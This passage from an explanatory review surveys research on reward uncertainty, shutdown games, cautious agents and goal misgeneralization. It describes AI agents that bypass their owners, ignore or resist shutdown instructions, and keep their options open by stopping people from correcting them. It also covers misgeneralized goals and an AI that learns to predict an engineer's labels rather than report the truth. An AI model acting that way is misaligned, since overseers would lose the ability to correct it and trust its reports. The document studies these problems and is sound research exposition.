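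Freedman and Gleave then assume that giving feedback is a burden. A household robot that asks before it picks up each mug is useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. They note that many of the disobedient robots in their examples pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected, which might be enough to prevent an immediate disaster. A commenter on their post thought the real danger is that the robot's model of people, or its prior over their values, is wrong, rather than human error itself, since a robot can cope with people's mistakes if it knows exactly what kind they make.

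Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows the reward perfectly may lack a fact about the world that its owner has, and so do something the owner knows to be disastrous. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that human oversight threatens any goal that an agent regards as settled. This argument assumes the agent is also confident in its own competence. An agent that expects to make errors, and expects people to catch them, has a reason to keep its overseers even after it has learned what they want.

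This reason to defer can become a reason not to when the AI knows things that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files on a computer. The owner knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Each possibility is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

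| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the owner can't tell which code it is proposing to run. The owner's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses the owner, even though the owner is perfectly rational and both want exactly the same thing. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the owner knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the owner knows. Between these extremes, giving the owner more information can make the assistant defer less.

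### Waiting for the answer

An agent may be unable to ask about its reward but expect to be told it later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* models an agent that learns nothing about the reward until a person reveals the whole reward function.

If the person has the same chance p of revealing it at every step, the agent can balance reward now against its later options by ordinary planning with the reward

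R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

where V*(s) is the best total the agent could achieve from state s under whichever reward function is revealed, and the average runs over the prior. The agent also discounts the future more heavily, by (1 − p)γ instead of γ.

Suppose a box is in a robot's way. With probability 0.9, crushing it is worth 1. With probability 0.1, the contents matter to someone and crushing it is worth −7. The expected value is 0.2, so a robot that expects to learn nothing more crushes the box. If the robot will learn in 5 steps whether the contents matter, and its discount factor γ is 0.9, it can wait and crush the box only if they don't. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.53, so it waits. If it will learn this only after 20 steps, waiting is worth just 0.11, so it crushes the box now.

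As the expected wait to learn the true reward grows toward infinity, the agent can do no better than maximize the mean reward. An agent that never learns the true reward is in the same position, so permanent ambiguity gives it no reason to keep its options open. The agent has reason to be cautious only if it might learn the true reward later, and that reason is weak if it would have to wait a long time.

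In this model the agent can't influence whether or when the answer comes. The paper warns that keeping options open may be a bad idea outside the model, since an agent that shares its environment with people might preserve its own options by stopping them from correcting it.

### A pessimist with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine hedging and deferring in one agent and prove what happens to each in the long run. The agent observes its rewards as it acts, rather than inferring them from human behavior. It is uncertain about which model of the world is true, including what rewards its future actions will bring.

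The agent selects its world-models from most to least probable under its posterior, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then plans for the worst case among them. A mentor, who might be a person, can act in its place. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

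Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring tends to 0. The agent could still ask occasional questions forever, and the theorem gives no rate at which the probability falls. But deference fades, as it does in the off-switch game, because the agent has less and less to gain from it.

The agent's caution doesn't fade. Cohen and Hutter show that if an event has never happened, such as some particular catastrophe, then with high probability the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time. The event has to be simple enough, in a technical sense, for the agent's world-models to detect, but the designers don't have to describe it or be able to recognize it.

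The proof depends on a permanent ambiguity. Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E agree with μ until the event E happens, after which every reward is 0. As long as E hasn't happened, the two predict the same observations, so no data can change the odds between them. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, and the worst-case value of causing E is 0. The agent chooses something else, or calls the mentor if every option has a worst-case value of 0.

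How high β has to be depends on the prior. The chance that the agent ever breaks precedent by itself is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of μ_E divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999. If the mentor acts first for a while and this experience raises w to 0.5, a β of 0.9995 is enough. The ratio c doesn't change, because nothing in that experience bears on it.

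This agent is the clearest proof that an ambiguity the data can't settle can keep an agent cautious permanently. But its hedging is what lasts, and that has the same drawback as in the robot that avoids a pot of gold. The agent avoids good events that have never happened as firmly as bad ones, unless the mentor causes them first. It can still improve on the mentor by familiar means. If the mentor chooses between two actions by coin toss and one yields twice the reward, the agent comes to favor that one. The agent is also an idealization, since nobody could compute its posterior except for very simple sets of models.

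### Is a wrong prior the real fault?

People who study assistance games disagree about how much fully updated deference matters. According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell's main reply to Yudkowsky was that the example is unfair, because the AI ends up certain of something terrible only if its designers assigned zero probability to every goal except paperclips and staples. If the AI's final reward function were slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any rule people now know how to write down will leave the AI with an average reward function far from human values, even after it has seen all the evidence.

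Russell's 99.9% figure measures results, and a reward function that fits every demonstration may still not be close in results. For example, the mild and harsh reward functions fit the robot's data equally well, but the rewards they assign to ice differ by 20.

In a comment on michaelcohen's post, Rohin Shah also did not find the problem of fully updated deference compelling, but had other objections to the approach. Shah thought that if those were resolved, it would be fine for an AI to maximize expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. Such an AI would be "aligned but not corrigible" (a corrigible system is one that accepts correction).

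A later forum debate began with a post arguing that the problem of fully updated deference is mostly the problem of having a wrong prior. One reader asked why designers shouldn't finish the learning first, inspect the result, and then deploy an AI with known preferences. The reply was that they should learn and inspect as much as they can, but still leave the AI some uncertainty, because they are unlikely to learn the preferences completely. Another participant responded to the post that uncertainty about utility produces no lasting willingness to be corrected, so designers still need a way of learning values that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers expect the prior to be wrong, or expect human values to be unidentifiable from the available data. They want an AI that accepts correction so that they don't have to solve that problem.

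These positions are compatible. An AI's refusal to be switched off does little harm if its prior and its model of people are right. If they are wrong, people need to be able to switch the AI off, but its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them. Leaving the AI with some uncertainty at deployment helps only with questions it still expects people to answer.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes a robot ignore human advice. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person advising the robot knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that leads the robot to believe the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about the reward, as the theory recommends, but it ignores all advice because it prefers the risky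 action either way. In 5% of cases, the robot has this error and the risky action is worth −50. This lowers the expected reward by 2.5, which is more than the robot gains on average from all the other cases.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it too. If the designers hard-code obedience to the instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if a path avoids the place where the instruction applies, the faulty robot takes it.

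Carey concludes that uncertainty can make an agent reliably obedient only if the agent is uncertain about everything that could matter. A shutdown button is supposed to work when the rest of the design has failed. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

Permanent ambiguity makes this kind of mistake harder to correct. Suppose the designers had given the harsh reward function a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Crossing without asking is then worth 2.8 and asking is worth 2.47, so the robot doesn't ask. Asking is the better choice only if the probability is above about 0.03, and demonstrations on pavement won't raise a probability that the designers set too low, however many the robot sees.

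### Deference without reward uncertainty

Several recent proposals give agents a reason to defer that doesn't depend on what they know about the reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with nearly any goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. The agent can refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. If it accepts, it gets the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a small bonus. It also maximizes only the reward for its present action.

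Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses all shutdown orders, 5 if it accepts them, and 9 if it first makes a detour to disable the shutdown signal. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting now scores 10.1, and the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent then has no reason to avoid being switched off, even if it is certain of its goal. But Hudson notes that nothing discourages the agent from blocking a shutdown signal if it loses no value by doing so.

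Another approach ranks obedience above everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores, with waiting for a person's decision ranked first and its task ranked last. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. In a single round of the off-switch game, such an agent always waits, however irrational the person is and whatever each of them knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, but keeps uncertainty for the separate problem of learning what the task is.

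Elliott Thornley proposed agents that compare only outcomes of the same length, and so have no preference between being shut down early and late. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and doesn't guarantee obedience. Clark treats the proposal as a real alternative because it rejects an assumption Clark's own argument needs, that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves out preference learning and studies when to use limited human oversight.

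These agents keep deferring after they have nothing left to learn, unlike agents that defer only to get information. They also defer whether or not it helps them. At the edge of the ice, a robot that ranks waiting above its task would message an owner who knows nothing about ice, take the 0.5 penalty, and do whatever the owner said.

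## Experiments with agents that represent their reward uncertainty

Researchers have built agents much like the imaginary delivery robot and tested them in small simulated worlds. Several of these agents avoided hazards about which their training data contained no information. This caution never came from ambiguity alone, but also depended on how the agents perceived the world, how they planned, and what else they could do.

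### Reading a reward function in context

The lava example comes from inverse reward design, a method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. Most robots treat the reward function an engineer writes as the definition of their goal. A robot using inverse reward design treats the function as evidence about what the engineer wants, and interprets it in light of the training environment the engineer had in mind.

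Each route has a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and a reward function is a list of weights w on those features. The engineer wants w* but writes down a proxy, w̃. The model assumes that engineers tend to write proxies that lead to good behavior in training, judged by what they really want:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of the routes the robot would take in the training environment if it pursued w̃, and β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

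P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the engineer might have written.

Suppose the robot's training route covers 10 squares of dirt and 2 of grass. Then w*·φ̃ is 10 times the weight on dirt, plus 2 times the weight on grass, plus 0 times the weight on lava. The lava term is also 0 for every other proxy in Z, because no route in the training environment crosses lava, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about the lava weight are the same as before the engineer wrote the proxy, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of 0.

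Computing Z is the hardest step, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. One shortcut is to sample a limited number of proxies. Another is to pretend that the engineer gave β demonstrations with the features φ̃ and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them, so that trusting the engineer more means assuming more demonstrations.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The engineer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with that of a robot that treated the proxy reward as the true reward.

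In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for lava, but the feature's weight never mattered in training. In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training. On the test maps, lava registers as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other, so a literal robot may mistake lava for the target and drive into it. The cautious robot can't tell which sensor the engineer would want it to trust, so it goes to a target that both sensors recognize. In both versions, the cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one.

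The remaining two versions have no lava feature, because the engineer has forgotten that lava might exist. Each kind of terrain produces 50 noisy numbers. In one version, the engineer fits a linear reward function directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. This worked about as well as using the ready-made features. Reward functions that penalize lava's pattern of numbers fit the training maps as well as the proxy does, so the robot takes them into account.

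In the other version, the engineer first trains a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and target, and bases the reward on its output. Every method did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava, so it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The cautious robot also had a harder inference problem, because it had to explain behavior planned on terrain the classifier had already labeled.

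The robot's behavior also depended on how it planned. It sampled possible weights from its posterior and planned for the worst of them, since planning with their mean would have ignored its uncertainty. It could choose one worst case for the whole route or a separate one for each square. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of another unfamiliar terrain. Under one sampled reward function, they are worth −5 and +5, and under another, +5 and −5. The whole route is worth 0 under both, so it looks harmless. If the robot instead takes the worst value for each square, both are worth −5, and it avoids the route.

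Planning square by square worked much better in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because a small sample of reward functions is more likely to include a pessimistic value for each terrain than to include a single function that is pessimistic about all of them. Of the three reference points they compared for measuring rewards, what the robot would have experienced in training worked best, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

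One suggested remedy for a robot that avoids a pot of gold along with the lava is to let it ask follow-up questions. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tried this on 12-by-12 grids. The robot collected a batch of environments and asked which of several reward functions would produce the best behavior in each. A program that knew the true reward function answered in place of a person.

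While the robot was still very unsure of the reward, its cautious routes earned much less than the best possible ones, and in one example it stayed close to where it started. This shortfall disappeared when the answers to its questions had almost settled the reward, at about the same time as a robot that maximized average reward reached its best performance. The questions therefore ended the robot's excessive caution only by removing the ambiguity. The method also worked when each new batch introduced unfamiliar features.

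### An agent that learns when to ask

In Lavaland, the designers chose a planner that would avoid unfamiliar terrain. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021; journal version 2025), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues wanted an agent to find out for itself which actions are cautious. Their agent learns a reward function from the rewards it receives, rather than from human behavior. It still faces permanent ambiguity because it never receives rewards for the new kinds of images it sees later.

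The agent trains on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and has eleven actions. Ten of them each name a digit, and earn a reward of 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. The eleventh stands for asking for help and always earns 0.25. The agent sees only numbered actions, so nothing marks the eleventh as special. The researchers then show it images of clothing and letters.

A single neural network that picks the action with the highest predicted reward requests help on less than 2% of the clothing images. For an image of a boot, it predicts the reward for each of ten labels, none of which fits, and it doesn't request help if any prediction is above 0.25.

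To represent the agent's uncertainty, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on the same digits, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The networks give similar outputs for digits but often give different outputs for boots. The agent then finds a policy using k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization. In each round, it draws N networks and works out how well its current policy would do if each were right. It keeps the k networks under which the policy does worst and changes the policy slightly to do better on those.

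After 100 rounds, the 1-of-20 version has learned from the most pessimistic network in each group of 20. The 10-of-10 version uses the average of all ten networks and so ignores their disagreement. Settings in between roughly maximize the average result in the worst k/N of cases, called the conditional value at risk.

Here is how often the agents asked for help.

| Images | Single network | 1-of-20, planning for all images | 1-of-20, planning for one image |
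|---|---|---|---|
| New digits | Almost never | Almost never | 2% |
| Clothing | Under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 6% | 68% |

The cautious agent still recognized nearly all the digits, so its caution didn't make it useless. The letters it failed to ask about were usually ones that look like digits, such as o, s and z.

The large gap between the last two columns has the same cause as the difference between planning by route and by square in Lavaland. Suppose each network is equally likely to predict a reward of 1 or 0 for calling a given boot a 7, independently for every image. If the agent plans for one image, at least one of the 20 networks will almost certainly predict 0, so asking for help is better. If it plans for 10,000 images together, every network predicts 1 for about half of them. The lowest of the 20 averages is about 0.49, which is more than the 0.25 for asking for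 help, so the agent guesses. Some caution remained in the experiment, probably because the real networks' errors weren't fully independent.

Planning for all the images together may be reasonable if mistakes are small and tend to cancel out. If a single mistake could do serious harm, the agent needs to consider each case separately. An agent can't determine which situation it is in from the number of networks that disagree.

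### Why asking looked safe

The agent has never asked for help with a boot, so its training data don't include the reward for doing so. A reward function that gives 0.25 for asking for help with digits and −5 for asking for help with boots fits those data perfectly. In principle, the agent should be as unsure about the help action as it is about the other actions.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain why the networks tend to agree on the reward for the help action, even on unfamiliar images. In its last layer, a network predicts the reward for an action by multiplying features of the image by a set of weights and adding a constant. For the help action, a constant of 0.25 with all the weights at 0 fits the data. Training methods often favor small weights, so all the networks tend toward this solution and predict 0.25 for any image. For the other ten actions, the networks need larger weights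 to tell the digits apart, and these weights produce widely varying predictions on unfamiliar images.

The agent is cautious because all 2,000 networks share an inductive bias. On clothing, they disagree about ten actions but agree about the eleventh, asking for help, even though the data don't cover any of these actions on clothing. This bias happens to match what people would want, but the agent would have asked for help with clothing just as readily if asking had been dangerous.

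A test with less data supports the explanation. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added a little noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits. Making the agent more risk-averse then no longer made it more cautious on new images. Less data left the agent more uncertain, but its networks had too few examples to learn that asking for help always gives the same reward and is therefore safe. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set.

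Some of the harder tasks have no action with a constant reward. In one, the agent again labels digits, but the reward for choosing label a is a + 1 if the label is right and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. A correct 9 earns 10 and a wrong 9 loses about 1.2, while a correct 0 earns 1 and a wrong 0 loses about 0.2. A blind guess earns −0.1 on average whatever the label, but the reward varies less for low labels. On clothing images, the risk-averse agents chose lower labels than the others.

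Another task adds a help action to this one, along with a signal that shows whether help is available. Asking earns a reward of 0.05 when help is available and loses about 1.2 when it isn't. On clothing images, the risk-averse agents asked for help much more often than the others when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and used low labels instead.

The last task is a simple driving game. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, and it loses 2 points for each space in the ditch and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they later appeared on the road, agents that planned with the average of the networks kept driving at nearly full speed. The risk-averse agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalized from crashes in the ditch to crashes on the road, even though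 the training data didn't require it.

This method is far from practical. The agent needs an exact model of how its environment responds to its actions, and in each round it fully evaluates its policy under every sampled network. Training the 2,000 networks took about 50 hours on a graphics processor for each image experiment.

### What the caution depended on

These agents became cautious when they could detect that something was new, had conflicting hypotheses about it, were risk-averse, and had a safe alternative. Other experiments help show how much each condition matters.

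Risk aversion is the easiest source of caution to isolate. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that knows the reward of every tile on a small grid except one. The single demonstration it sees is consistent with that tile being either good or bad. When the learner plans with the mean of its posterior, going through the unknown tile is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2, so it goes through. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean of the same posterior, the value of going through falls to 2.7 and it goes around.

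An agent can also look risk-averse when it isn't. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated ground robot on demonstrations that kept almost entirely to asphalt in an area without mud. A standard method that returns a single reward function gave mud a weight of 0 and grass a weight of −0.3, so its robot preferred mud to grass. In three test scenarios, 31%, 17% and 90% of that robot's route was in mud, compared with 21%, 0% and 0% for a Bayesian robot that used a posterior over reward functions with a uniform prior. In the second scenario, avoiding the mud made the Bayesian robot's route about 60% longer.

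The robot was supposed to assume the worst about any terrain for which its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.99. Its uncertainty about mud was only 0.98, so it used the average weight instead. It still avoided mud because the weights could only range from −2 to 1, and the demonstrations had already given asphalt a 1, so any unknown terrain would average less. The designers' choice of range therefore caused the behavior that they seem to attribute to risk aversion. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot would have assumed the worst about both mud and grass, giving each a weight of −2.

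An agent can remain risk-averse after its uncertainty is resolved if the danger is real. In a driving test in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a shortcut is better than a detour on average but leads to a crash in about 27% of drives. The uncertainty is about the probability of a crash, so more data can resolve it. An agent that considers a set of possible crash probabilities avoids the shortcut before it has seen any crash, and it still avoids the shortcut after learning the true probability because the risk is high. An agent facing permanent ambiguity can never replace its uncertainty with a known risk.

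Exact Bayesian calculation is feasible only in small problems, and approximations can easily discard uncertainty about the reward that should be permanent. Bajgar and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one called AVRIL on 100 random grids. An agent's 90% intervals should contain the true reward 90% of the time. Their method's intervals did, while AVRIL's contained it only 52% of the time. On a 3-by-3 grid, raising one of AVRIL's settings from 0.2 to 0.5 made it almost certain of the reward in eight of the nine squares, and lowering the setting to 0.1 essentially returned it to its prior. A designer could therefore remove the agent's caution by changing this setting, without touching the data or the prior.

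The agent's hypotheses also have to include the right reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if their robot saw terrain only as color values, probably no linear function of those values would describe what the engineer wants. Its posterior would then spread over reward functions that are all wrong.

An agent can't be cautious about a change it doesn't register. Ellis and colleagues' robot needed a ready-made feature for mud, and the classifier in Lavaland hid much of what was distinctive about lava. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports a less obvious failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, everything in the scene was still familiar and only the arrangement had changed, as at the shuttle stop. The agent could hand control to a mentor who knew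 the goal, but using methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to decide when to do so, including one that used an ensemble, worked no better than deciding at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a much subtler change than those the methods usually have to detect.

For caution to help, the agent also needs safe options. In Bajgar and colleagues' 100 random grids, the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. Returns were scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. A cautious policy that planned for the worst tenth of the posterior averaged 49.7 in those cases, compared with 49.0 for a policy that planned with the mean. Under the true reward, the cautious policy scored 66.9 and the other scored 70.8. Caution gained almost nothing in the worst cases, probably because most routes crossed unfamiliar squares and the agent had few safe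 ones to choose from.

*Learning When Not to Learn* avoids this problem by assuming that its agent can always abstain for a reward of 0 and that similar situations have similar rewards. Acting may be arbitrarily harmful, so the agent acts only inside a region it has reason to trust, and its average regret per round goes to zero. The designers guarantee that abstaining is safe, whereas the agent in the digit experiments had to learn the value of its help action from data. A car on a motorway or a machine halfway through an operation may have no safe way to abstain.

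## Experiments with agents that learn a single goal

The agents in the lava and digit experiments were cautious because their designers made them keep many candidate reward functions and compare them. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such step. The designers write a reward function, the agent tries actions, and the training algorithm adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. This produces a single policy. Once that policy earns nearly all the available reward, the adjustments become very small, and the network contains no record of other policies that would have done equally well.

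Ambiguity arises here even though the agent receives its rewards directly rather than inferring them from someone's behavior. The rewards come only in training situations, where pursuing any of several goals may earn exactly the same amount. A Bayesian learner would keep all these goals in its posterior. In ordinary training, inductive bias selects one, and the policy's behavior doesn't show that others fit the rewards equally well. The single network in *Learning to Be Cautious* had this problem, and it hardly ever asked for help with pictures of clothing.

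### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They used CoinRun, the game in Plaut's experiments, where a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, which were too varied for it to succeed by memorizing a few routes, and it learned to reach the coin reliably.

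When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. It still dodged the enemies, so its skills had carried over and only its goal was wrong. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, later trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that moves and jumps to the right at random got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

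The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. The agent appears to do that, but when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, it ran through and kept going right in all 114 runs that got that far. Their training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to scenes at the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. An agent with the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall. The same training process had therefore produced two different wrong goals, one in each network, and neither had hurt performance in training.

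The designers' reward function was correct throughout. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, where an observer has seen an agent in too few environments to know what the agent values. In CoinRun, the agent itself has seen too few environments.

### What a lemma can and can't establish

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version. Let S be the set of distributions available for training, U the reward function that the designers use, and Ũ some other reward function. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if

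the optimal policies for U under σ = the optimal policies for Ũ under σ, for every σ in S

An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal under each of them. Two goals, U and Ũ, diverge substantially if there is some distribution where every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. In CoinRun, U rewards getting the coin and Ũ rewards reaching the end of the level. The goals are ambiguous while the coin stays at the end, and they diverge when it moves.

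Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new situations but performs very badly as measured by U.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may produce it. Because the goals diverge, it does very badly by U on some new distribution.

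The lemma doesn't show how likely this is, because its conclusion can be no stronger than the "may" in its assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. A method that produces the wrong agent once in a million runs could meet that definition, and so could one that produces it almost every time. Real training algorithms have biases, so their indifference partly reflects what the developers don't know. If developers could show that their algorithm always produced agents that pursue coins rather than walls, the lemma would no longer apply to it.

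Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study honesty. Suppose an engineer trains an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, and every label the engineer gives is right. The AI may learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two goals lead to different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people would most want the AI's opinion. If the engineer instead makes predictable mistakes during training, the ambiguity disappears, and every robustly capable agent will repeat those mistakes because it was rewarded for agreeing with the engineer.

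### Whether a learned program would be uncertain

Rohin Shah thinks assistance games are a great framework, but his main reason for not working on them is that a capable network may not learn to be unsure of its goal in the way they recommend. In deep learning, training searches for a program that performs well, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. For the safety argument to work, that program would itself have to keep track of several things people might want and narrow them down by watching people. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs, and only some of the many programs that behave correctly there reason like an uncertain assistant. Shah would be more excited about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers could write in the uncertainty themselves.

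Training the delivery robot on pavement and grass can't favor a program for having doubts about ice, because those doubts never affect what the robot does on either surface. Training therefore leaves open both the value of ice and whether the robot has any doubt about it, and inductive bias settles both. If anything, that bias seems likely to work against doubt, since keeping track of several goals uses part of the network and doesn't increase reward during training.

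Designers could add training situations in which the program gets more reward for asking a person than for guessing. The program would then learn to ask in those situations. It might also ask about ice, but that again depends on how it generalizes, which the training data don't determine.

### Which goal the bias selects

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they involve simpler features or because agents achieve them more often. One of their tasks rewards an agent only for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

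In another task, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Training had not favored either one, and designers who wanted an agent that seeks lines would not have gotten one.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 108 agents. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

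The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between two objects before. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right 89.7% of the time. An agent can therefore act as if it has settled preferences about things whose value its training left completely open.

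In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. Both groups used similar networks and the same training algorithm, so it would be unsafe to generalize that "agents go by color". But Brown and Young could partly predict their own agents' bias from the training history. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until they add up to a fixed target, and the values of more salient features rise faster.

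Suppose the target is 4 and shape is twice as salient as color. In the model, a feature's share grows with the square of its salience, so training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 3.2 and "red" a value of 0.8. The agent will then choose a black cross over a red ring about 92% of the time. If the designers then train it on a black cross, "cross" already supplies 3.2 of the 4, so "black" gains only 0.16, compared with 0.8 in a fresh agent. "Red" keeps its 0.8 because the new training doesn't involve it. In the experiments, too, old values persisted and established features limited how much value new ones gained.

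The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. This is encouraging for designers who want to predict an agent's behavior before deploying it. However, the mazes were tiny, and each combination of goals had only one training run.

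Inductive bias can also favor the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and then let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. These agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Their training data also fit the goal "go to the last fifth of the level, then look for a coin", so it was inductive bias that ruled out this wrong goal, presumably because "get the coin" was now the easiest goal that worked.

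The same remedy worked more slowly in a maze where the agent looked for cheese. Langosco and colleagues started with the cheese always in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region where it could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A little variety may be enough to make an agent favor the intended goal, but the amount needed depends on the task, and good training scores don't show whether the agent has come to favor that goal.

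### Training on the situations that separate the goals

A more direct remedy is to include training situations in which the goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's goal generalized much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how rare such levels can be before training fails.

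A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls short on the true one by more than a constant C. A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are distinguishing. The dangerous case has α close to 0 and β close to 1.

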